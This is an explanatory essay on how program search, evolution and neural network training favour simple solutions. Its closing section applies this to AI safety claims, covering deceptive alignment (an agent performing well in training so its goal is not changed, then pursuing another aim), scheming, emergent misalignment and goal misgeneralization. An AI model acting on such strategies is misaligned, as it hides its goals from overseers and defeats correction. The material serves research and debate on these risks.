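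Some researchers ask the model for brevity as well. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) predict what a person or robot will do next by having a language model write programs that explain that person or robot's actions so far. They instruct the model to keep the code concise, and justify this with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Their method was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, but none of those represented behaviour as programs, so the comparison can't show whether asking for conciseness helped.

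In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) rely on a language model's knowledge without a length penalty. They show the model 100 labelled examples, ask for up to five programs, and keep the one with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. Their error bound depends on how often the model proposes a good program, how many programs it proposes, and how many examples they hold back for choosing among them, but not on program length.

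They tried this on 13 yes-or-no tasks. GPT-5 Thinking, with access to tools, found programs that were 100% accurate on new inputs for ten of them, including testing whether a 100-digit number is prime. A genetic algorithm without a language model scored between 47% and 54% on twelve of the tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

Two of the harder tasks help separate the effect of familiarity from that of length. In one, the program had to add 47 to the number before testing whether it was prime. This takes only a few more characters, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% with GPT-5 Thinking and from 100% to 68.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other task used SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Python's standard library includes it, so a correct program can be very short, but no model did better than chance. The models therefore needed examples that led them to the right idea, even when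 a short solution existed.

This is evidence that a language model's knowledge guides the search, but weaker evidence that the knowledge acts as a regularizer. The genetic algorithm may have failed because it never found a good program, rather than because it chose an overfitted one. DIO-Agent's language model also had broad knowledge of code, but a third of the programs that passed its examples overfitted.

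A more direct test would be to give Claude the same quantities for building detectors, but with meaningless labels and no description of what they measure. Claude could still combine 30 of them, but it would have much less information about which ones should matter. A wider gap between training and held-out scores would then support the conjecture.

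## Simplicity that evolution and neural network training favour without a penalty

Language models and simpler search methods favour some programs over others before selection has any effect. Two mechanisms can push a search towards simple solutions even when the score doesn't depend on size. In GP, crossover does more damage to programs that consist mostly of working code. In many systems, including neural networks, there are far more ways to encode simple behaviour than complex behaviour, so random variation finds simple behaviour more often. Experiments support both mechanisms, but neither ensures that a search finds the shortest solution or one that generalizes.

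### Crossover as a hidden size penalty

Evolved programs usually bloat, but in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), Nordin and Banzhaf argued that evolution still favours brevity, though only in working code. They distinguished a program's effective length, which excludes introns, from its absolute length, which includes them.

Because introns protect a program from crossover, it passes on its behaviour intact more often if working code makes up a small share of its length. Nordin and Banzhaf expressed this as an effective fitness, which determines how many copies of the program's behaviour reach the next generation:

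*f*_e = *f* − *p*_c × *f* × (*C*_e / *C*_a) × *p*_d

Here *f* is ordinary fitness, with higher values better, and *p*_c is the probability that a program undergoes crossover. *C*_e and *C*_a are its effective and absolute lengths, and *p*_d is the probability that a crossover in working code makes the program worse. The formula assumes that programs become parents in proportion to their fitness. With *p*_c = 0.9 and *p*_d = 0.8, it gives these values:

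| Program | Fitness | Working instructions | Introns | Effective fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| Shorter and just as accurate | 10 | 30 | 50 | 7.3 |
| Shorter but less accurate | 9 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |
| Original with more introns | 10 | 50 | 150 | 8.2 |

Shortening the working code helps a program spread, even if the program loses some accuracy. Nordin and Banzhaf consider this undesirable in most situations, because a run can settle on a short but incomplete solution. Adding introns also helps a program spread, so working code can shrink while programs grow. But a large excess of introns weakens the pressure to shorten the working code. In the original program, cutting the working code from 50 instructions to 30 raises effective fitness by 14%. If the program had 450 introns, the same cut would raise it by only 3%.

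Nordin and Banzhaf looked for this pattern in a population of 2,000 programs, which had to reproduce a polynomial with large constants from ten fitness cases. To measure effective length, they replaced each instruction in turn with one that does nothing and checked whether any output changed. Lengths changed little up to about generation 7, while fitness was improving quickly. The working code then shrank, and it stayed short when the total length later grew exponentially. As the introns accumulated, more crossovers had no effect on fitness.

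This is good evidence that evolution can shorten working code without a penalty, but the experiment had no held-out test, so it doesn't show whether the shorter code generalized better. Nordin and Banzhaf expected that it would, partly because of Kinnear's results with sorting programs.

They also pointed out an important exception. Suppose the fitness cases are the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a program returns x·x if x is below 4 and 0 otherwise. The second branch never affects a fitness case, so it counts as an intron and the effective length is short. The program is still wrong for every whole number above 3. Crossover creates no pressure to remove this branch, and may even favour it, because harmless code protects the rest of the program. The procedure for simplifying Push programs, by contrast, deletes this kind of code.

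Nordin and Banzhaf suggested removing such branches with an ordinary size penalty, perhaps one that rises towards the end of a run. When they tried a moderate, constant penalty, it removed the introns completely, but the run never reached the best solution. One reason may be that, in their formula, *C*_e / *C*_a equals 1 without introns, so every crossover falls in working code and good programs lose the most to crossover damage.

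### Why simple behaviour is common

The other mechanism works without crossover. Suppose programs have ten instructions, each chosen from 16 possibilities, and one of the 16 means "stop". If a behaviour takes three instructions and a stop, the other six positions can hold anything, so at least 16⁶ programs (about 17 million) produce it. If a behaviour takes eight instructions and a stop, only one position is free. If we count only programs that begin with the shortest version of each behaviour, random sampling would find the simpler one about a million times as often.

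The ratio would be the same for programs of 100 instructions. Langdon concluded more generally that, above a certain size, the proportion of programs that compute each function doesn't depend on their length. Langdon proved this for linear programs such as machine code and found experimental evidence for it in trees. A population of long programs can therefore be as biased towards simple behaviour as a population of shorter ones, so bloat alone needn't weaken that bias.

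Biologists call an organism's genetic instructions its genotype and the resulting traits its phenotype. In GP, the genotype is the code and the phenotype is what the code does. In *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022) describe neutrality as the fact that some mutations don't change the phenotype. All the genotypes that produce the same phenotype form a neutral space. In *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa (2024) attribute GP's tendency to find simple solutions to the number of genotypes in these spaces.

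The same tendency is a disadvantage when the right answer is complicated. *Evolving Complexity is Hard* (2022) examined logic circuits in two forms of GP and found that evolution had difficulty discovering complex phenotypes, partly because most phenotypes are rare.

Both mechanisms would produce short working code inside long programs, as Banzhaf and Bakurov found in evolved trees, so their finding can't show which one was responsible. Evolving the same programs by mutation alone could separate the two, because it removes the damage from crossover but leaves the number of genotypes unchanged.

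### A bound on complex outputs

In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) turned the counting argument into a bound that applies to many systems. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object. A string that repeats "01" 500 times has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of 1,000 random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself.

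No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. Researchers instead use the length of a compressed file or a similar measure. Dingle and colleagues mostly used a version of Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. Such measures can overestimate complexity. For example, a compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, although a short program can print them.

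Their bound is

*P*(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

*P*(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen input produces output *x*, and *K*(*x*) is the estimated complexity of *x*. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the system but not on the output. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, an output with a complexity of 10 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and one with 20 bits at most about 1 in a million.

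The bound holds because anyone who knows the system can list its outputs with their probabilities and give the most common outputs the shortest codewords. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets a codeword of about 11 bits. Since each codeword describes its output, an output without a short description can't be common.

This works only if the system's rules are simple, since otherwise the description would have to include them. Dingle and colleagues also require the system to be nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. And it mustn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compressor can't shorten.

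They demonstrated the first condition with a system that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a random table of 1,024 plus and minus ones, then turns each result into a 0 or a 1. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. When they instead built the table by shifting one simple row, the system favoured simple outputs.

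The same condition matters in GP, where the user chooses the operations. Nordin and Banzhaf warn that a single operation could contain a long list of special cases, which would make complicated behaviour easy to produce.

The bound limits how common complex outputs can be, but simple outputs can be rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* finds that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so random sampling seldom produces these outputs.

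Complex outputs can also be more common as a group. An output with ten more bits of complexity may be 1,024 times less likely, but there can be 1,024 times as many outputs that complex. A random input would then be equally likely to produce an output of either complexity.

### Symmetry without selection for symmetry

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues tested whether this bias survives natural selection. They simulated the evolution of shapes made of square tiles. Each genome was a string of bits that specified up to 16 kinds of tile and which sides stuck together. Fitness was highest for shapes with exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit.

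Only 17 of these shapes, just over one in a million, have fourfold rotational symmetry, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. Selection among the 16-tile shapes can't explain this, because they all had the same fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf's mechanism can't explain it either, because the simulations used mutation without crossover. Symmetric shapes repeat their parts and need fewer kinds of connection, so more genomes produce them.

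Johnston and colleagues call the process the arrival of the frequent. Selection can act only on variants that have appeared, and variants that many genotypes produce appear sooner and more often. A common variant can therefore take over before a better but rarer one arises.

Similar patterns appear in nature. In a database of 34,287 protein complexes, the most common structures were simple and highly symmetric. RNA molecules of 30 units can fold into about three million structures, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. Those structures were mostly simple, and their frequencies in nature correlated at 0.71 with their frequencies among random sequences.

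The natural examples are weaker evidence than the simulation, because their histories are unknown and selection may have favoured some simple structures. Johnston and colleagues think the very close match between their tile model and real proteins is probably partly due to chance. They also expect the bias to be weak for complicated traits that depend on many genes. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a computer model of how body shapes develop, but notes that clear evidence will be harder to get for real development than for molecules.

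These studies show that simplicity can become common without being useful. None of them tested whether simple phenotypes generalize, and generalization hardly applies to a shape made of tiles.

### The same bias in neural networks

A neural network computes its output using numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce the error on examples. Modern networks often have more weights than examples and could memorize every example, yet they usually predict new cases well. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed that the counting bound explains this. The rules that turn weights into behaviour are simple and nonlinear, and many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, so random weights should produce simple behaviour unusually often.

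A network may be biased towards simple functions and still generalize for another reason. To test whether the bias explains generalization, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed its strength by giving networks larger random starting weights. In a deep network with a common type of unit, large weights make the output change chaotically with the input, which weakens the preference for simple functions.

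Their main tasks had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a 128-bit string describes everything a network does. The researchers measured each network's functional complexity by applying Lempel–Ziv compression to this string. The networks all had ten layers of 40 units, so they were all the same size. Each learned 64 of the answers perfectly and then had to predict the other 64.

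The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing.

Even with the weakened bias, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If a function's probability halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If its probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), functions 100 bits more complex are, as a group, about a million times as likely.

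The researchers also set a complexity limit, similar to a hard size limit in GP, and discarded every trained network whose function exceeded it. When the limit was below the target's complexity, networks typically couldn't fit the training data. Raising it above that level steadily increased the random learner's errors, as the counting theorem would suggest, but hardly affected the networks with the strong bias. These networks rarely chose complicated functions, so the limit discarded few of them. A size penalty in GP may likewise do little when the search already favours simple behaviour.

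Changing the starting weights might have affected training in other ways. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted which functions training would find, based on how often random weights produced functions of each complexity and how well such functions could fit the data. The predictions matched the main results of training for both kinds of network, which makes it more likely that the bias itself caused the difference.

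The evidence from larger tasks is less direct, because the researchers couldn't compress a complete list of outputs and instead estimated how densely each network's decision boundaries were packed. Networks with larger starting weights also predicted new cases less accurately on two standard image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). When the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complicated, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank.

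Mingard and colleagues say they are explaining why large networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that training adds to the initial bias.

### Training networks to have short descriptions

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2022) made brevity an explicit goal of training in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. They evolved networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time, minimizing the combined description length of the network and the data. Ordinary training follows smooth slopes, so it can't directly minimize this total, which jumps when a connection appears or disappears.

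One task was to predict the symbols in strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Other tasks used three matching groups of symbols or required adding numbers. The evolved networks were small and often perfectly accurate. Because the networks were small enough to understand, Lan and colleagues could prove that some work for sequences of any length, which is much stronger evidence of generalization than success on a held-out test. But evolution also chose the structure of these networks, so comparing them with ordinary networks can't show that the goal of brevity caused all of their success.

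*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compared description length with the usual penalties on weights, which add up their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Some networks started with perfect solutions. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved these networks away from the perfect solutions, while description length favoured the perfect solutions over approximations.

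A weight can be small but take many bits to write down. If a code stores weights as fractions, 10 is short and 0.1234, or 617/5,000, is long. The L2 penalty is 100 for a weight of 10 and about 0.015 for a weight of 0.1234.

This difference can affect generalization. A network might add 1 to a counter for every a, subtract 1 for every b and predict the end of the string when the counter falls below 0.5. Reducing the first weight from 1 to 0.99 lowers an L1 or L2 penalty and doesn't change the network's behaviour on strings with up to 50 a's, but on longer strings the network predicts the end too early. If the training strings are all short, a penalty on the size of weights favours the network that generalizes worse, while a penalty on description length favours the weight of exactly 1.

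Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to get the same benefit by using ordinary training methods on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They proved that, under some ways of measuring a transformer's description length, the shortest description of the data comes within a constant number of bits of what the best program could achieve as the network's size and running time grow. They also designed a smooth version of such a measure that standard optimizers could work on, which favours weights that cluster around a few values.

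They tested it on parity, the task of telling whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained some transformers from random weights and started another from a short solution they had built by hand. All reached 100% accuracy on the training data:

| Starting weights | Training goal | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training answers | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
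| Random | Fit the data | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Short description | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The optimizer didn't reach the short solution from random weights. It ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long as the handmade one, and its accuracy on sequences of unfamiliar lengths was not much better than guessing. The training goal gave the handmade solution a far better score, so the goal wasn't at fault. Shaw and colleagues found the same problem in a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. One likely cause in that network was that the expected weight values merged into a single broad cluster, so precise weights needed long descriptions.

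The comparison shows that a short, general solution existed and that standard training missed it. It is weaker evidence that short solutions usually generalize, because the researchers built this one to be correct.

### Small weights and short programs

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that, for one class of networks, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function depends on the length of the shortest program for that function. This seems to make special training goals unnecessary, because developers already commonly use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

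The theorem applies to transformers that run the same layer repeatedly, use as much memory as they need and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Divide each weight by δ, raise its absolute value to a power *p* of at least 1 and add up the results. For *p* = 2, this is the sum of squares that an L2 penalty uses. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for a function, the smallest possible sum satisfies

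smallest sum ~ *K* / log₂ *K*

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K* grows without limit.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a small sum means few non-zero weights. A program can reproduce a network by listing those weights and their positions. With *n* non-zero weights, each position takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a network with few of them always has a fairly short program. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large table of weights, then adds a small circuit that reads and runs it.

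For programs of realistic length, the match can be loose. For a million-bit program, the formula gives a sum of about 50,000, but the table in Musat's proof would need about 375,000 non-zero weights to store the program, plus more for the circuit that reads it. A more efficient construction might exist at that size, but the theorem doesn't imply that one does.

The ratio also allows large absolute differences in program length. Two functions whose shortest programs differ by 1% could need almost the same total weight, but for programs about a million bits long, that 1% is 10,000 bits. So the function with the smallest weights may not have the shortest program.

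Musat's theorem is consistent with what Abudy and colleagues found. It compares the simplest networks that compute a given function exactly on every input. The counter that adds 0.99 computes a different function from the one that adds 1, although both fit the short training strings. The theorem also concerns what happens as programs become very long, whereas the perfect networks for these tasks are tiny.

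Musat also proved that minimizing the training error plus a suitable weight penalty compresses the data nearly as well as possible, where "nearly" again means that the ratio approaches 1. But the right penalty strength depends on the length of the best description, which the user doesn't know in advance. The result is about the best solution that exists, and Musat states that it doesn't cover the dynamics of training. This limitation matters because the optimizer in the parity experiment never got close to the best known solution.

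### Likely, short and correct

A very short program can compute parity by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. Yet the transformers that started from random weights didn't find a general solution. This is consistent with the counting bound, which limits how common complex behaviour can be but doesn't require every simple behaviour to be common.

Musat tested whether small weights could link short programs to likely ones. As looped networks with independent random weights get larger, their expected number of non-zero weights either grows without limit, in which case networks with small total weight almost never occur, or stays finite, in which case almost no network ever produces any output. The theorem about the smallest weights therefore doesn't imply that random weights favour short programs. Earlier work had found a better match between random weights and simple functions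 in networks without loops.

The solution a search is most likely to find can also be too simple. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the function that strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. All these functions fitted the training data, so the networks' errors on new inputs came partly from too strong a bias towards simplicity. These networks still did better than the weakly biased ones because the targets were also fairly simple, but they lost that advantage on very complex targets.

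*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite of Occam's razor for hard problems. It argues that problems such as recognizing objects, which took evolution millions of years to solve, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple solution that appears to work probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that predicts the right answer in the available data. It may pass a held-out test if the test data contain the same feature, but then fail in use. The paper proposes training a small network first. If it does well on a problem that ought to be hard, the data probably contain a shortcut.

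## Claims that AI training selects the simplest goal

A shortcut can also take the form of a goal. If an AI system chooses its actions by how well they serve some aim, different aims can lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour afterwards. Some AI safety researchers expect training to produce an unintended aim, for a reason that resembles Occam's razor:

1. Among solutions that score well, training favours simple ones.
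2. Some unintended goal that scores well is simpler to encode than the intended goal.
3. Training therefore tends to produce a system with an unintended goal.

The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same measure of simplicity. A goal that takes few words to state in English may take many weights to encode in a network.

A separate argument is that many more unintended goals than intended ones would score well, so training will probably produce an unintended one, even if it is no simpler than the intended goal. People often treat the two arguments as one, but they can fail for different reasons.

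### Red doors and hidden aims

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made both arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper is about networks that search for actions or plans that do well by an internal objective, which may differ from the objective used to train them. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things get the same score. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, only the door-seeking agent still does what its developers intended.

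Their counting argument is that when training can't distinguish between many objectives, each wrong one is another way to score well, so most high-scoring networks of this kind will have a wrong objective. Sometimes the training data contain the missing information but selection can't use it. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes with the light, the timing shows that the reward depends on the light. But training scores only behaviour, and an agent that values pressing the button behaves exactly like one that values the light.

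They also argue that, with so many wrong objectives available, several will usually be simpler than any right one. Their example is human evolution, which selected for spreading genes. Caring about that directly would have required an inborn model of DNA. Caring about food and pain requires much less, because people can sense both. They expect nearly all training methods to favour simplicity, partly because a network of limited size has more room to improve its score if it encodes everything compactly.

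A large set of goals tends to contain a simpler one than a small set does, but developers don't choose the intended goal at random, and they often choose one that is easy to write down, such as winning a game.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest exposing wrong goals by training in situations where those goals lead to bad scores. They warn that this gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets longer, because the number of shorter goals doubles with each added bit. There are about a million possible goals shorter than 20 bits and about a trillion shorter than 40.

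The counting theorem gives a more hopeful estimate, because one situation can rule out many goals. If every wrong goal would cause a mistake in at least 10% of situations, about 170 random situations are enough to expose all the wrong goals shorter than 20 bits with 95% confidence. For goals shorter than 40 bits, about 310 are enough.

That calculation doesn't cover a goal that causes no mistakes in training, which is the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues most. In their example, a robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible in five runs, but training rewards corner A. Training can change the robot only after the first two runs. If the robot goes to B at once, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A twice, it can go to B in the other three runs. They call this deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends beyond the next training update,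 some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of being changed will end.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

Carlsmith (2023) examined both arguments in detail in *Scheming AIs*. He used "scheming" to mean performing well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He put its probability at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

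The counting argument again starts from the variety of possible goals. If training rewards a system for collecting gold coins, a system that isn't scheming must value gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until it has more power.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version of this argument, which infers a high probability of getting a schemer directly from the number of possible schemers. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but someone who prefers Mexican food will still eat it. Training is also a powerful selection process. Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training steps could offset this if each step halved the number of remaining goals, and a large training run may have over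 a million steps.

This reply works only if schemers and other systems score differently in training. If they score equally well, a million training steps may leave the ratio of schemers to other systems unchanged. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might score lower because they have to do extra reasoning, such as working out why good performance serves their goals and watching for a chance to stop cooperating.

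Carlsmith does find a "hazy" version of the argument persuasive. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith admits this is unprincipled and informal.

*Scheming AIs* gives the simplicity argument little independent weight, partly because "simple" is ambiguous. It can refer to the length of a program that reproduces what the network does, or to the number of weights the network uses. Some people use it to mean "probable before training", which makes the argument's first premise true by definition and therefore uninformative.

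The possible savings also look small. Carlsmith supposes that a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the network. Even that overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to do well in training. The only possible saving is in the extra weights needed to turn a concept the network already has into a goal.

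Carlsmith imagines a network that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with simple ones first. A goal could then be a number that points to a concept on the list. Pointing to concept 125,355 takes 17 bits, 13 more than pointing to concept 15.

Whether 13 bits is a lot depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity helps only by freeing up capacity for better performance, 13 bits is negligible in a network with a trillion weights. But if each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a solution, a goal that is 13 bits simpler is 8,192 times as likely. The first premise doesn't specify which is closer to the truth, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that each extra bit halves the probability.

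### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks always overfit. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, so by that reasoning training should nearly always produce a function that fails on new data.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the examples would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, but trained networks do generalize to new problems.

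This is true even though networks can overfit. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions and reached 98.5%.

The objection refutes any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. But Evan Hubinger and others replied in the discussion of the essay that one should count settings of a network's weights rather than functions, because more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting this way, one would expect good generalization, as in the experiments on networks with random weights.

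A made-up example shows how this changes the argument about goals. Suppose a network stores its goal in 20 bits, and a goal that needs fewer leaves the remaining bits free to take any value:

| Kind of goal | Number of goals | Bits needed for each | Settings that produce this kind of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 15 | 32 |
| Simple but unintended | 100 | 10 | 102,400 |
| Complicated and unintended | 10,000 | 20 | 10,000 |

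The complicated goals are 100 times as numerous as the simple unintended ones but have only about a tenth as many settings. Together, the unintended goals still have far more settings than the intended one. But if the intended goal needed only 3 bits, it would have 131,072 settings, more than all the others combined. So weighting the count answers the overfitting objection but makes the argument depend on its second premise, that the intended goal is relatively complicated.

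One commenter on the essay described counting and simplicity as two sides of the same coin. Another asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weights. Counting does add something in the example, because no single unintended goal has more than 1,024 settings, and their total is large because there are so many of these goals.

Belrose and Pope similarly parodied the simplicity argument. In their version, a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting, because an overfitted network could do something very simple outside the training data, such as returning the same answer for every input. This parody is less convincing, because the network would still need a long lookup table for the training answers. A schemer needs no such table, because the same goal gives it a reason to perform well on every example.

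Their other objections don't depend on the parody. They doubt that networks have a separate place for a goal, and instead expect a collection of habits that people may or may not describe as pursuing a goal. They also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can escape. They think the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

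*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between these estimates. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which is about the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. Similarly, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how one counts goals.

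A critic replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any method of counting that wasn't designed to favour them. The author answered that most possible DNA for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counting method is from how developers train AI systems.

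### Which solution training finds

Developers can test these claims by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on examples that fit two different solutions. If all the examples give harmful medical advice, for instance, the model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to behave badly in general.

Models trained on narrowly harmful examples often learn to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used new datasets of such examples to produce it in models with as few as 500 million weights. Their misaligned models were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. They also produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that changes one part of the network's calculation along a single direction.

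This looks like a preference for simplicity, because "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine". The small adapter shows that broad misalignment doesn't require a large change to the network, but not that narrow misalignment would require a larger one.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues later argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. A solution can be easier in that it fits the examples better, requires a smaller change to the weights, or keeps working when the weights are slightly disturbed. None of these is the same as having a short description. For instance, a smaller weight can take more bits to write down.

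In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task to try to reach other solutions. They found no strong runs in which the model behaved better on other questions while fitting the training data at least as well. This suggests that standard training doesn't easily reach the narrow solution, but that solution could be hard to reach even if it isn't more complicated.

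Li and colleagues also provide evidence that the models didn't learn one general rule. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice or insecure computer code and then scored the answers to 822 other prompts for evilness. Answers tended to be more evil when the prompt was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had learned to behave badly everywhere wouldn't show this pattern.

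The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each network with the best result. But other results support the same conclusion. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The internal changes associated with misalignment in models trained on medical advice were similar to those in models trained on financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction) but unrelated to those in models trained on insecure code (−0.04).

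So training on examples of bad behaviour often spreads the behaviour beyond those examples, but how far it spreads depends on what the model already treats as similar. This pattern could still reflect a simplicity bias if the measure of simplicity depends on the model's existing concepts, but it is poor evidence for a bias towards whichever goal is shortest in English.

The effect is also sensitive to details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this result depended largely on differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason for the broad generalization is still contested, and cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

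Experiments with simulated agents involve something closer to goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, but many training levels have the cheese in the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, agents that did badly at finding it tended to do well at reaching the corner. They had learned to pursue the wrong goal competently. Few training levels separated the cheese from the corner, so the result doesn't depend on the corner being simpler to represent, though it may be.

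A small change to the training levels can correct such a mistake. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions a similar game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge and the agent learned to go right instead of collecting it. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although many strange goals would still have fitted the new levels.

The order of training can matter too. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one goal and then another, with goals defined by features such as shape and colour. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order could significantly change what the agents ended up valuing. Preferences from early training also persisted after later training. The order wouldn't matter if training always selected the simplest goal that fitted everything it had rewarded.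 If the simplest goal only had to fit the latest stage, the early preferences should have disappeared.

### Carrying the lesson over from evolved programs

The evidence on evolved programs is relevant to these claims mainly because some of it concerns selection in general. Any method that scores only behaviour can't distinguish solutions that behave the same way in every test, so its other biases determine which one it selects. An agent that seeks red things instead of doors resembles the program that passed its tests by returning sorted lists unchanged. In both cases, a few different tests would help more than many of the same kind. The comparison also doesn't require an explicit penalty, because evolution and network training both favour simple behaviour without one.

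But this comparison doesn't always support the pessimistic conclusion. When programs had to pass varied tests, simplifying them made many more of them general than it broke. Whether a preference for simplicity helped depended on whether the tests exposed the short programs that were wrong. Applying this to AI systems requires knowing whether training exposes the simple unintended goals, and we can't learn that by counting such goals.

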